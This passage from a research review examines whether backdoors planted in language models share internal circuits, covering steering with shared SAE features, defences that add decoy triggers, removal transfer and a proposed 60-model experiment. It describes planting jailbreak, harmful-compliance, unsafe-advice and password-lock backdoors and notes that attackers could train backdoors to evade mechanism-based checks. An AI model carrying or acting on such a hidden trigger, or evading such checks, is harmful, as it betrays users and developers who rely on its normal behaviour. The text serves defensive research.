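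In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues repeated the search for Llama's refusal backdoor with heads as the only units. Removing 3.6% of the heads, about 37, cut the ASR from 100% to 6.6%. So the same backdoor can look like a set of heads or a set of neurons, depending on which units the search can select. The result also suggests that it matters whether heads are chosen jointly or scored individually. In *Backdoor Attribution*, removing 32 individually scored heads left the refusal backdoor's ASR at 69.5%, although the model and the trigger were different.

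Across the two routes, *Backdoor Attribution* and Lasnier and colleagues use the most similar methods. Both insert a head's average output from triggered runs into untriggered ones, rank the heads by how much the payload's probability rises, and then ablate the highest-ranked heads. In Gaperon-8B, ablation had no significant effect on the French trigger but weakened the German one. In the fine-tuned models, it nearly eliminated some backdoors and barely affected others. Results vary so much within each route that they show no clear difference between the routes, though the two studies also used different baselines and measures of the damage.

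Researchers can isolate the effect of the insertion method only by planting the same backdoor by both routes. Souly and colleagues come closest. They trained Pythia through continued pre-training and GPT-3.5-turbo through fine-tuning to switch to German in response to the same Latin phrase. But these are different models, and Pythia was trained on documents while GPT-3.5-turbo was trained on questions with answers. The study measured only behaviour, and outside researchers cannot patch GPT-3.5-turbo because OpenAI has not released its weights. Pythia's weights and intermediate checkpoints are public, so a researcher could fine-tune a clean copy on the same poisoned text and use a single method to compare its backdoor circuit with the one from continued pre-training.

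## Experiments that test one mechanism across many backdoors

Kulumba and colleagues mapped one backdoor in detail. Other researchers have planted many backdoors, in copies of one model or all in the same model, and checked whether a single intervention affects them all. These experiments reveal less about each circuit, but they test more directly whether different backdoors share a mechanism.

Mahmoud and colleagues make the strongest claim, concluding that many backdoors pass through "a shared representational bottleneck" rather than each trigger having its own mechanism.

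### Choosing five features from three backdoors

They planted seven backdoors in separate copies of Qwen3-8B, six with LoRA fine-tuning and one with BadEdit. They used three to choose features: a jailbreak, a backdoor that makes the model write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and a password lock, which makes the model answer only if the prompt contains a password. They held back the other four for testing. One makes the model refuse harmless requests, one makes it give unsafe advice for a particular country, and two make it mislabel sentiment, one inserted by fine-tuning and the other by BadEdit.

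For each source backdoor, the team listed the ten SAE features whose average activation on triggered prompts differed most between the original and backdoored models, the same comparison they used for the inductive backdoor. They used 100 prompts per backdoor and a public SAE with about 65,000 features. Five features were on at least two of the three lists.

Chance can't explain this overlap, because three random lists of ten would share about 0.005 features on average. The shared features could be common to backdoors, or this kind of fine-tuning could change them regardless of the behaviour being trained.

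### Results for each backdoor

The team steered the model with one feature at a time, suppressing it on triggered prompts and amplifying it on untriggered ones. In each cell of the table, the figure before the slash is the percentage fall in attack success rate after suppression, and the figure after it is the percentage of untriggered prompts that produced the payload after amplification.

| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
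|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (source) | 98 / 58 | 89 / 2 | 98 / 44 | 16 / 68 | 56 / 72 |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" (source) | 100 / 1 | 97 / 98 | 8 / 1 | 3 / 36 | 100 / 47 |
| Password lock (source) | 0 / 100 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 94 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 83 |
| Refusal | 0 / 1 | 100 / 39 | 44 / 11 | 68 / 5 | 30 / 3 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 14 / 78 | 81 / 0 | 79 / 13 | 8 / 14 | 65 / 29 |
| Sentiment, fine-tuned | 0 / 89 | 0 / 71 | 96 / 76 | 4 / 91 | 0 / 65 |
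| Sentiment, weight-edited | 22 / 10 | 5 / 13 | 42 / 30 | 7 / 26 | 3 / 11 |

Suppressing feature F33881 transfers best, affecting all four held-out backdoors. It almost eliminates the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor but cuts the weight-edited one by only 42%. These two backdoors have the same kind of payload, so the difference may come from how they were inserted. Suppressing feature F25828 eliminates refusal and cuts unsafe advice by 81%, but has no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor.

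The features to suppress therefore depend on the backdoor, and a defender facing an unknown backdoor would not know which to choose. Suppressing all five features at once would show whether a single fixed intervention is enough.

Suppressing the features has no effect on the password lock. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the lock's "inverted polarity", since its trigger restores normal answers instead of causing bad ones. That explains why amplification breaks the lock, but not why suppression fails. If the password worked by activating these features, suppressing them should make the model refuse even when given the password. The results suggest that the features are sufficient to unlock the model but not necessary.

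For comparison, the team tried two directions that don't depend on an SAE. The first is the average difference between triggered and untriggered activations in a single source backdoor. Subtracting it cut refusal by 77% and unsafe advice by 39%, but barely affected either sentiment backdoor. The average reduction across the four held-out backdoors was about 30%, compared with 65% for F33881. The second direction comes from a version of the defection probe, built from 50 yes/no questions. Adding it produced the wrong sentiment label every time, but subtracting it reduced the sentiment backdoors' effect by less than 4%.

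### What the five features could represent

The selection method can't distinguish a response to the trigger from a general effect of fine-tuning. Suppose, as an invented example, that a feature averages 2 in the original model and 6 in the backdoored one on triggered prompts. It would rank highly, with a shift of 4. But if it also rises from 2 to 6 on untriggered prompts, it does not respond to the trigger. A better score would subtract this general change:

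trigger-specific shift = shift on triggered prompts − shift on untriggered prompts

The source backdoors are also more alike than their payloads. The team used the same LoRA settings for all of them. For both the password lock and the "watching" backdoor, they took training examples from the Alpaca dataset and used school mathematics questions to look for features. The password lock is an especially odd source, because a locked model should behave most like the original on triggered prompts. Features that changed on those prompts may reflect the fine-tuning more than the lock.

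Mahmoud and colleagues do not report a control with harmless fine-tuning. Training a copy of the model on ordinary Alpaca answers with the same settings would show which of the five features change without a backdoor. Bricken and colleagues included a similar control in their sleeper-agent work.

Steering is better evidence than the overlap between lists, but it could also work by disrupting the model. Suppressing F25828 lowers harmful compliance by 89% and refusal by 100%, although these payloads are near opposites. A feature for a general "triggered" state could have this effect, but so could damage to the model, because incoherent text is neither a refusal nor a useful answer to a harmful request. Suppressing random features of similar strength would help to distinguish the two explanations, but there is no such control.

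The effects of amplification are harder to explain as damage to the model when the payload is specific. Amplifying F25828 made the model write the "watching" message on 98% of untriggered prompts. Random disruption would be very unlikely to produce that, so this feature must be connected to that backdoor in some way.

The sentiment results are less convincing. The task has only two labels, and all five features produce the wrong one on at least 65% of prompts in the fine-tuned model. That model may simply be easy to push towards one label. The jailbreak results need similar caution, since Hughes and colleagues found that random tokens can often make a backdoored model comply.

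Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features switch the model into another mode of behaviour, which would explain why the same features work for such different payloads. If so, they might also respond to harmless changes of mode, such as when a system prompt tells the model to play a character. The features would then be part of a general mechanism that backdoors use, and suppressing them could interfere with how the model follows ordinary instructions. The team says the features' precise meaning and role in the circuit remain unclear.

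They also say the mechanism is not universal. The result for weight editing was weaker, and the five features did not reliably control their inductive backdoor about Israel.

### Detecting backdoors the classifier has not seen

The team also tested whether shared features can detect active backdoors in six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. SAE features in one model have no direct counterparts in another, so these tests evaluate the method rather than the five Qwen features.

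For each model, they took the ten features that changed most in the jailbreak backdoor and trained a classifier to separate triggered from untriggered prompts. According to the main text, they then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. The table gives the range of each method's average AUC across the six models:

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Best single SAE feature | 0.70–0.87 |
| Classifier using ten SAE features | 0.60–0.81 |
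| Defection probes | 0.40–0.74 |
| Average difference between triggered and untriggered activations | 0.47–0.67 |
| Direction taken from the change in weights | 0.25–0.63 |

The SAE methods usually do best, but several choices make their results look better than a defender should expect. The averages include the jailbreak backdoor itself and leave out the weight-edited one, for which the classifier's AUC was 0.52, close to chance. Without the jailbreak backdoor, the classifier's average in Qwen3-8B over the other six falls from 0.78 to 0.72. The table also uses whichever of two kinds of classifier did better in each model.

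A more serious problem is that the appendix describes training classifiers on features "from each backdoored model". If the team did this, the classifiers were trained on the same backdoors they were supposed to detect. The results would then show that the features contain information about each trigger, but not that one classifier transfers between them.

The untriggered prompts were the triggered prompts with the trigger deleted, so a feature that responds to any unusual insertion could score well. The same is true of other studies that didn't use fake triggers.

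Defection probes had AUCs above 0.99 on Anthropic's sleeper agents, where triggered and normal activations lay far apart. Their much lower scores here suggest that this wide separation is not typical of backdoors.

### Blocking the features during training

Mahmoud and colleagues then tried to stop backdoors from forming. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), suppresses the directions of the shared features during training, so the model is less likely to use those features to learn the backdoor. The defender must control the fine-tuning but does not need to know the trigger.

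In Qwen3-8B, CAFT reduced the attack success rates as follows:

| Backdoor | Ordinary fine-tuning | CAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak (source) | 95% | 3% |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" (source) | 100% | 0% |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 89% | 2% |
| Sentiment | 100% | 9% |

The last two rows are the better test of transfer, because the team did not use those backdoors to choose the features. CAFT worked less well on refusal, and it had little effect on unsafe advice in Gemma-3-4B, where the success rate fell only from 32% to 29%.

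Success could mean either that the backdoors need these features or that CAFT makes any narrow behaviour hard to learn, as removing the persona directions did in Nadaf's experiment. One control would be to block random features instead. Another would be to check whether a model trained with CAFT can still learn a harmless conditional behaviour, such as answering in French after a certain phrase.

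Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were similar after CAFT and ordinary fine-tuning. But Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored about 25% in both cases, the score expected from guessing among four answers. Either fine-tuning had badly damaged these models or the scoring had failed, so their results can't show that CAFT preserves knowledge.

### Planting known backdoors beside an unknown one

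Some defenders try to use shared mechanisms by adding their own backdoors. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025, later published at ACL 2026), Lin, Yu and colleagues started with a Qwen2.5-7B model that wrote "Aha" before its answer whenever a prompt contained "Current year: 2024". To simulate a defender who doesn't know this trigger, they trained the model to write "What can I say" after either of two new triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi".

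Lin and colleagues then plotted the activations at the last input token. In the middle layers, the triggers produced different, complicated patterns. In the final layer, prompts with the old trigger lay close to those with the new ones and away from normal prompts. They call this backdoor aggregation.

The added training probably created much of this similarity. The researchers explain that the new payload overwrites the old one, so the attacker's trigger then also produces "What can I say". Once different triggers lead to the same next word, their final-layer vectors should be similar, because the model chooses the next word from those vectors. The training also penalised differences between the final-layer vectors for the defender's two triggers.

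An ablation experiment gives more direct evidence that the mechanisms differed beforehand. In each layer, the researchers made one attention head at a time spread its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it. Before they added their triggers, the attacker's backdoor depended most on layer 18. Afterwards it depended most on layer 4, like the new ones. In another model, whose jailbreak backdoor came from poisoned human feedback, the changes were larger:

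| Layer | Fall in attack success before adding triggers | Fall afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 93% |
| 5 | 97% | 22% |
| 6 | 22% | 85% |
| 7 | 19% | 96% |
| 11 | 97% | 20% |

The shift in the critical layers suggests that the backdoors did not already share a circuit. However, the payload also changed, so some of the shift may come from producing a different output.

The attacker's trigger was absent from the new training data, so the overwriting still needs explaining. The model may have learned to write "What can I say" after any phrase that seems out of place. An unfamiliar phrase that was never a trigger would test this. If the model gave the same response to that phrase, the transfer would come from how broadly the model recognises triggers.

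Defenders can use this transfer. In a second stage, Lin and colleagues trained the model to answer normally after their own triggers, and the attacker's backdoor mostly disappeared too. In Qwen, the average success rate for word, phrase and paragraph triggers fell from 99% to 4%, while ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left it at 90%. A trigger based on sentence structure was more resistant, and still succeeded 23% of the time in Llama-3-8B after the defence. This is some evidence that transfer is weaker when the unknown trigger is not a fixed string.

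### Whether harmless insertions overlap as much

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested a similar defence with a useful control. They combined an attacker's poisoned examples with four triggers of their own, such as "mn" and "bb", each followed by a string of random words. The attacker's trigger was either "cf", a fixed sentence, a sentence structure or a writing style, and its payload was insults or refusal.

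After training Llama-2-7B on both sets, they measured how each trigger shifts the final-layer activation at the end of the prompt. They found the plane that best captures the attacker's shifts, then calculated the share of another shift Δ that lies in it,

r = |projection of Δ onto the plane|² / |Δ|²

For a random plane, this share would be at most about 0.1%. The defender's triggers scored 22–47%, which looks like strong evidence for a common mechanism. But harmless changes to the prompt also scored far above the random level:

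| Attacker's trigger | Harmless change | Insults: defender's trigger / harmless change | Refusal: defender's trigger / harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | "zxfv" | 43% / 47% | 47% / 44% |
| Fixed sentence | "David loves soccer." | 24% / 26% | 38% / 35% |
| Sentence structure | Paraphrase | 29% / 16% | 39% / 14% |
| Writing style | Paraphrase | 22% / 17% | 28% / 13% |

For "cf" and the fixed sentence, almost all of the overlap could therefore come from inserting something unusual. "zxfv" may also have become a trigger itself, in which case it would not be a harmless control. Checking the model's answers to these prompts would show whether it had.

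Kim and Lee consider the control most informative for the structure and style attacks, where the gaps are larger. But for those attacks they compared an inserted token with a paraphrase, and the two may shift the activation differently even in a clean model. Inserting "zxfv" for all four attacks would be a fairer comparison.

Kim and Lee also found that adding more triggers can make the defence fail. In Qwen3-1.7B, the full defence with four triggers reduced the insult backdoors' success rate to 0.5% or less, but with six, the attacks succeeded 39–97% of the time. They suggest that the model had learned to give a special response to anything unusual. The same kind of broad recognition could explain the overwriting in *Backdoor Collapse*.

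Both studies found the similarity after training on the attacker's and defender's triggers, so they do not establish that independently planted backdoors resemble each other. Among other defences, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) aims to remove unknown backdoors through shared internal mechanisms, and *Plato's Form* (2026) reuses a pool of backdoor vectors to clean models of the same architecture. In *Plato's Form*, choosing vectors to match the expected attack worked better than choosing them at random, so the kind of attack still mattered.

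### Removing one backdoor and losing others

Bouger and colleagues provide a better test, because they trained models to ignore one trigger and then measured what happened to the others. They planted eight backdoors in the same model, each triggered by three rare words. The payloads were French, German, cheerful text, gloomy text, capitals, lower case and two fixed sentences.

The researchers removed a backdoor by training the model for 20 more steps on web text, adding the backdoor's trigger to 1% of the examples but leaving the text after it unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that change capitalisation also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers did not, so the extra training alone does not explain the suppression.

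By contrast, removing other kinds of backdoor left the fixed-sentence ones, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE", almost intact, although removing either of these weakened some of the others.

Bouger and colleagues warn that the model may only have learned to ignore any three odd words. But the fixed-sentence backdoors survived even though their triggers have the same form, which suggests this is not the full explanation. Transfer seems to depend partly on the payload. Language and capitalisation backdoors may share part of a mechanism for changing the form of a text while continuing it, whereas a memorised sentence may need a different mechanism. The fixed-sentence backdoors might also be stronger and need more training to remove.

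The researchers repeated the experiment with Gaperon-8B, whose French and German backdoors date from pre-training. Removing either backdoor also removed the other, which is consistent with the features the two triggers share in that model. It also weakened a lower-case backdoor they had added later, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors. This is the clearest evidence that backdoors inserted in different ways can share some of their mechanism, although the lower-case backdoor came from further training on web text, not from instruction tuning or weight editing.

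To explain the transfer, the team measured how far each removal changed the output of every attention head and MLP on prompts containing a given trigger. They added up the differences between two such profiles:

distance = Σ |change from removing backdoor A − change from removing backdoor B|

The more closely a removal's profile matched that of removing the target backdoor directly, the less often the target backdoor still worked. The distance between the two profiles and the target backdoor's remaining success rate had an average rank correlation of 0.88–0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in Gaperon-8B.

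This relationship does not establish that similar changes cause the transfer, because the distance could fall as a result of the transfer succeeding. Once the French trigger stops working, the model continues in English whichever removal was responsible, so its activations should resemble those after direct removal. The distance also compares only the size of the change in each component, and two removals could change the same head by equal amounts in unrelated directions.

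### Several triggers for one payload

In another experiment, the backdoors differed only in their triggers. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, fine-tuned models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to misclassify texts containing "James Bond", "Martin King" or "Paris France". Training a model on all three triggers instead of one changed each trigger's success rate by no more than two percentage points.

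They infer that the triggers occupy "distinct and non-conflicting regions" of the model's internal space. But three triggers with the same payload would not conflict even if the model processed them identically after recognising them. The result is therefore compatible with either three separate circuits or one circuit that can be activated in three ways.

They then combined "James Bond" with other triggers whose tokens have more or less similar embeddings. In Llama-3.2-3B, this changed how strictly the model recognised the phrase:

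| Test input | "James Bond" alone | With very similar triggers | With less similar triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| "James" | 43% | 71% | 43% |
| "James" and "Bond", 20 tokens apart | 44% | 86% | 46% |

An unrelated name, "Tom Jerry", produced the target label about 20% of the time. The less similar group shows that adding triggers is not enough to broaden recognition. Similar triggers seem to teach the model a looser rule, so that part of a phrase can activate the backdoor and its tokens can be far apart. This suggests that the model can recognise triggers with similar embeddings through a shared mechanism, although Sivapiromrat and colleagues did not trace the circuits. Patching the activation from "Martin King" into a prompt without a trigger, one layer at a time, would show at which layers it can replace the signal from "James Bond".

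## The evidence needed before one circuit can stand for a class

Kulumba and colleagues say that confirming their three stages beyond French would require fully analysing a second reliable trigger for another language. That analysis would still cover only language switches. Supporting a claim about a wider class of backdoors requires testing more models, with a design that rules out other reasons why two circuits might look alike or different.

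### Naming the class and the claim

The claim that backdoor circuits generalise is too vague to test unless it specifies which triggers, payloads, insertion routes and models it covers. It also needs to specify whether the backdoors share components, directions or only stages. Otherwise, evidence that they share stages could be mistaken for evidence that they share a feature a defender could suppress.

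Researchers can measure some properties of a circuit more reliably than others. *CircuitSteer* (2026) extracted circuits for toxicity and sycophancy from Gemma-2-2B twice each, using a different random draw of examples each time. The connections in the two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, but the steering vectors built from them had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. Each vector averages over many features, so replacing a few connections hardly changes it. The claim that two circuits share a direction may therefore hold even if they don't share the same components.

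The number of backdoors also limits the claim. As an illustration, suppose a researcher draws n backdoors at random from a class and all of them have some property. If a share p of the class has it, the probability of this result is pⁿ. Setting that to 0.05 gives the 95% lower bound on the share:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Backdoors examined, all with the property | Lower bound on the share of the class |
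|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |

After one backdoor has been fully mapped, 95% of the backdoors in its class could still work differently. Training the same backdoor five times does not lower that figure, because the sample is still one backdoor.

Even these figures are optimistic, since there is no defined population of backdoors to sample from. Researchers study the ones that are easy to plant and measure. They could instead sample at random from a long list of triggers and payloads, but the bound would then apply only to that list.

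### Changing one property at a time

If two backdoors differ in both trigger and payload, a difference between their circuits could come from either. The three backdoors in *SafeSeek* have this problem because Yu and colleagues gave each trigger its own payload.

The surrounding prompts have to stay the same too. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that a model can use different circuits for different wordings of one task. They took 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects, and found the most important connections for each prompt. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. In one case, a circuit taken from one prompt was meant to encourage plural verbs, but patching it on another prompt made the model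 favour singular ones.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found a smaller effect. Paraphrasing the prompts gave circuits with an average Jaccard index of 0.80. But they did not paraphrase the verb-agreement task, and they averaged scores over many prompts before selecting a circuit, which can hide differences between templates.

If a study tests a password at the end of a question and a topic trigger in a news article, a difference between the circuits it finds could come from the prompts rather than the triggers.

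### Using one method and one measure

Changing the search method can alter a circuit more than changing the task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, from five models. They used two methods that estimate the effects of patching from gradients. The circuits the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while the circuits one of the methods found for two different tasks averaged 0.56. If two teams mapped a one-token backdoor and the Latin phrase with different methods, they could not attribute a low overlap to the triggers.

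The settings used within a method also affect which circuit it finds. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, in a task where the model has to complete a year with a later one. Two of them gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections, with error rates of 20% and 19%, but the circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). The strength of the noise used to corrupt prompts also changed the circuit, much as the choice of corruption changed the layer 3 result in Gaperon.

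The type of ablation can determine whether a group of neurons seems to matter. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that appeared to help it choose the right capital city from two options. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to rephrased and new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing, because the activations are nearly the same on every question. The model relies on this constant output, which shows no sign of containing information about the particular city.

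Zeroing a group of heads might disable every backdoor in a study only because the model always needs those heads, and this could be mistaken for evidence of a shared circuit. A better test would be to replace the heads' outputs with their outputs on an input that resembles the trigger but doesn't activate the backdoor, such as a fake Latin phrase.

Comparisons also need a common measure of success. Attack success rate can fall because the model is broken. In one *SafeSeek* test, Yu and colleagues left out one of the method's training techniques. The resulting model had an attack success rate of zero, but it also scored zero on mathematics and 25.9% on a four-choice knowledge test, about what guessing would give. A continuous measure, such as Nadaf's difference in log-probability between two answers, would work for both language switching and harmful compliance. Researchers should report it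 alongside tests of ordinary abilities.

Studies of different triggers also need to use the same definition of keeping a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every output of the selected components, rather than only the selected connections, could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Repeating the search and the training

Even with the same method, a second search may not find the same circuit. Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts 100 times and repeated the search on each sample. Across three tasks and three models, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The researchers tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

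Some of this instability comes from the search methods. Wu and colleagues scored connections in a new way and found circuits at least as consistent as those from the older method. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), the circuits from three searches with different seeds and examples overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0. The method in *Certified Circuits* (2026) kept overlap above 0.95 across 40 seeds, but it was tested on image classifiers rather than language models.

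Retraining the model adds another source of variation. The random seed determines, among other things, the order of the training examples and the starting values of new weights. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), small models trained to match brackets usually relied on attention in layer 1, but one reached comparable accuracy using layer 0. By contrast, four models trained from different seeds in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) had very similar large-scale structure. Copies of a backdoor might likewise go through the same stages but use different components. A researcher who trains only one copy of each backdoor could therefore mistake a difference caused by the seed for one caused by the trigger.

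The overlap between seeds also provides a scale for judging the overlap between triggers. As an illustration, suppose backdoors with different triggers have a Jaccard index of 0.33, while copies of the same backdoor trained with different seeds have an index of 0.40. Chance would give about 0.005 for lists of ten heads in a model like Gaperon-8B. The scaled overlap is

(between triggers − chance) / (between seeds − chance) = (0.33 − 0.005) / (0.40 − 0.005) = 0.82

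In this example, even an index as low as 0.33 is 82% of the way from chance to 0.40, the overlap between copies of one backdoor trained with different seeds. The 0.33 matches the figure for Gaperon-8B's French and German triggers. The 0.40 is invented, because Gaperon's developers have not retrained it with other seeds.

Bayat Makou and colleagues provide real figures for a similar calculation, although they repeated the search rather than the training. In Pythia-1.4b, pairs of circuits for copying tokens had an average Jaccard index of 0.385 when their tokens were equally common and 0.366 when they were not. Each circuit contained about 2.8% of the model's connections, so the index expected by chance is roughly 0.014. The scaled overlap is therefore 0.95, which means that circuits for common and rare tokens are almost as similar as circuits from repeated searches on equally common tokens.

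Comparisons of SAE features must account for differences between the SAEs themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn different features, with less overlap between larger SAEs. If researchers trained a new SAE for each backdoored model, features might fail to match even when the models used the same directions.

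### Predicting a circuit before looking for it

A test on a new trigger is more informative if researchers write down their predictions first, because almost any result can be made to fit the stages of recognition, transmission and output afterwards. For example, they could use the results for the Latin phrase to predict that the new trigger's signal will reach the last token of the trigger by layer 7, that French-English probes will not detect it in layers 17 to 26, and that patching the last MLP will recover more than half of the effect.

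The next step is to test the predicted circuit in the new backdoor, because overlap alone poorly predicts whether it will work. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two of these circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.46. On one variant, the circuit found for it recovered 93% of the model's behaviour, but the other variant's circuit recovered only 39%. The circuits in Pythia-1.4b overlapped less, yet mostly worked on one another's inputs.

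Researchers also disagree about how often different-looking circuits are interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that their circuits were interchangeable, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven choices in the analysis, reports that its circuits were not. Backdoor researchers therefore can't assume either result.

A failed prediction can also mislead, because a model may have several ways to produce the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found multiple circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. Yavuz found something similar in three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to his enemy Scar. Patching 12 neurons with their activations from the first step often made a model prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba". In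 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, at least two non-overlapping groups of these neurons could each produce the change alone.

If a new backdoor still works after researchers remove the predicted attention heads, other heads may be doing the same job. Researchers should predict the effect of adding the backdoor signal as well as removing it. They should also test the intervention on inputs that nearly match the trigger, to check that it is specific to the backdoor.

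### Controls with harmless behaviours

Models reuse components across ordinary tasks, which makes it more plausible that backdoors share them too. Li and Subramani cite earlier work on GPT-2 Medium in which a circuit for identifying the recipient in a sentence shared 78% of its attention heads with a circuit for naming an object's colour.

Their own results suggest that much of this reuse is very general. With one search method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen were entire MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the start of the text. Two backdoors could easily share components like these, but a defender who removed them would damage the whole model.

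Individual neurons, by contrast, were task-specific, and ablating a task's own neurons hurt it by 27 to 29 points more than ablating another task's. But only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other examples' circuits. A search for shared heads may therefore find components that every task needs, while a search for neurons may miss what two prompts with the same trigger have in common.

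For this reason, chance is often too low a baseline for overlap. If the heads for each trigger had a Jaccard index of 0.20 with those for an unrelated task, the scaled overlap in the earlier illustration would be

(0.33 − 0.20) / (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.65

instead of 0.82.

Two kinds of training control are also necessary, and most studies of transfer between backdoors lack them. The first is ordinary fine-tuning with the same settings but no hidden condition, which shows what fine-tuning changes when there is no backdoor.

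The second is a harmless conditional behaviour, such as answering in bullet points after "/list". A backdoor differs mainly in what its creator intends, so a model might learn both in the same way. If both used the same feature, an alarm based on that feature would also go off for legitimate commands.

Controls that ablate random components need to be repeated with several random sets. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), one random set of heads in Pythia 1B gave a result of 36%, but eight further sets averaged 8%. Relying on a single set could make a real circuit look unimportant or an irrelevant one look important.

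### A design with 60 models

These requirements fit into a single experiment. Researchers would start from one open model shortly before the end of its pre-training, so that its heads and directions can be compared across copies. Every copy would complete pre-training and then receive the same instruction and safety training. The copies would differ in four ways:

- **Trigger:** one token, a nine-token phrase, or a topic such as football
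- **Payload:** switching to French, or complying with harmful requests
- **Insertion route:** poisoned text in the last part of pre-training, or in the later fine-tuning
- **Seed:** five for each combination

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 60 models. Both routes should use the same poisoned text, so that its format does not differ between them. The routes would still differ in the amount of clean training after the poisoning, which is part of what distinguishes them in practice.

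Each part of the question depends on a different comparison:

| What differs | What stays the same | Pairs of models | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | Trigger, payload and route | 120 | How similar copies of one backdoor are |
| Trigger | Payload and route | 300 | Whether the kind of trigger changes the circuit |
| Payload | Trigger and route | 150 | Whether the kind of output changes it |
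| Route | Trigger and payload | 150 | Whether the way the backdoor was inserted changes it |

The seeds may also differ in the last three rows, so the first row is needed as a baseline. The pairs are not independent, because each model appears in many of them, so uncertainty should be estimated by resampling models rather than pairs.

Researchers should calculate the overlap between circuits separately for early, middle and late layers. If changing the trigger changes only the early layers, and the later layers match as well across triggers as they do across seeds, then recognition is specific to the trigger but the rest of the circuit generalises. A defender could then concentrate on the later layers. If those layers change with the payload, the defence would have to be specific to a payload.

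The effects may also depend on one another. For example, the kind of trigger might matter when the payload is harmful compliance but not when it is French output. A claim about triggers would then have to name the payload. Varying each property in only one setting would not reveal this.

The design also lets researchers test predictions. They could map 11 of the 12 combinations, write down what they expect for the last one, and only then examine it. If the prediction failed, they could compare that combination's five models to see whether it failed consistently or only in a single training run.

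The two training controls would add 20 models if each used both routes, with five seeds per route. That number is realistic, since Hughes and colleagues have trained about 800 backdoored models, although repeating the end of pre-training would take more compute than fine-tuning.

The main weakness is that one example represents each kind of trigger. A result for football might not hold for other topics, let alone for dates or writing styles, and adding seeds would not fix this. Using ten topics would increase the number of models with topic triggers from 20 to 200. To train fewer models, one could use a single seed for most of the added topics and use the original five seeds to estimate how much training runs vary.

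### Attackers who change the circuit

Even if all 60 models share a mechanism, an adversary's backdoor might not use it, because attackers can train backdoors to leave different internal traces from ordinary ones.

A claim limited to ordinary poisoning would still be useful. Someone who puts documents on the public web, or slips examples into a fine-tuning dataset, usually doesn't control how the developer trains the model, so they can't directly penalise it for using a known circuit. Their choice of examples can still influence what the model learns, as Khilar's decoy phrases did, but this gives them less control than running the training themselves.

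If poisoned data reliably produced a recognisable mechanism, developers could check for that mechanism in models they train on data from outside sources. They would need other safeguards for models whose weights came from an untrusted supplier, who could have trained the backdoor to pass the check.
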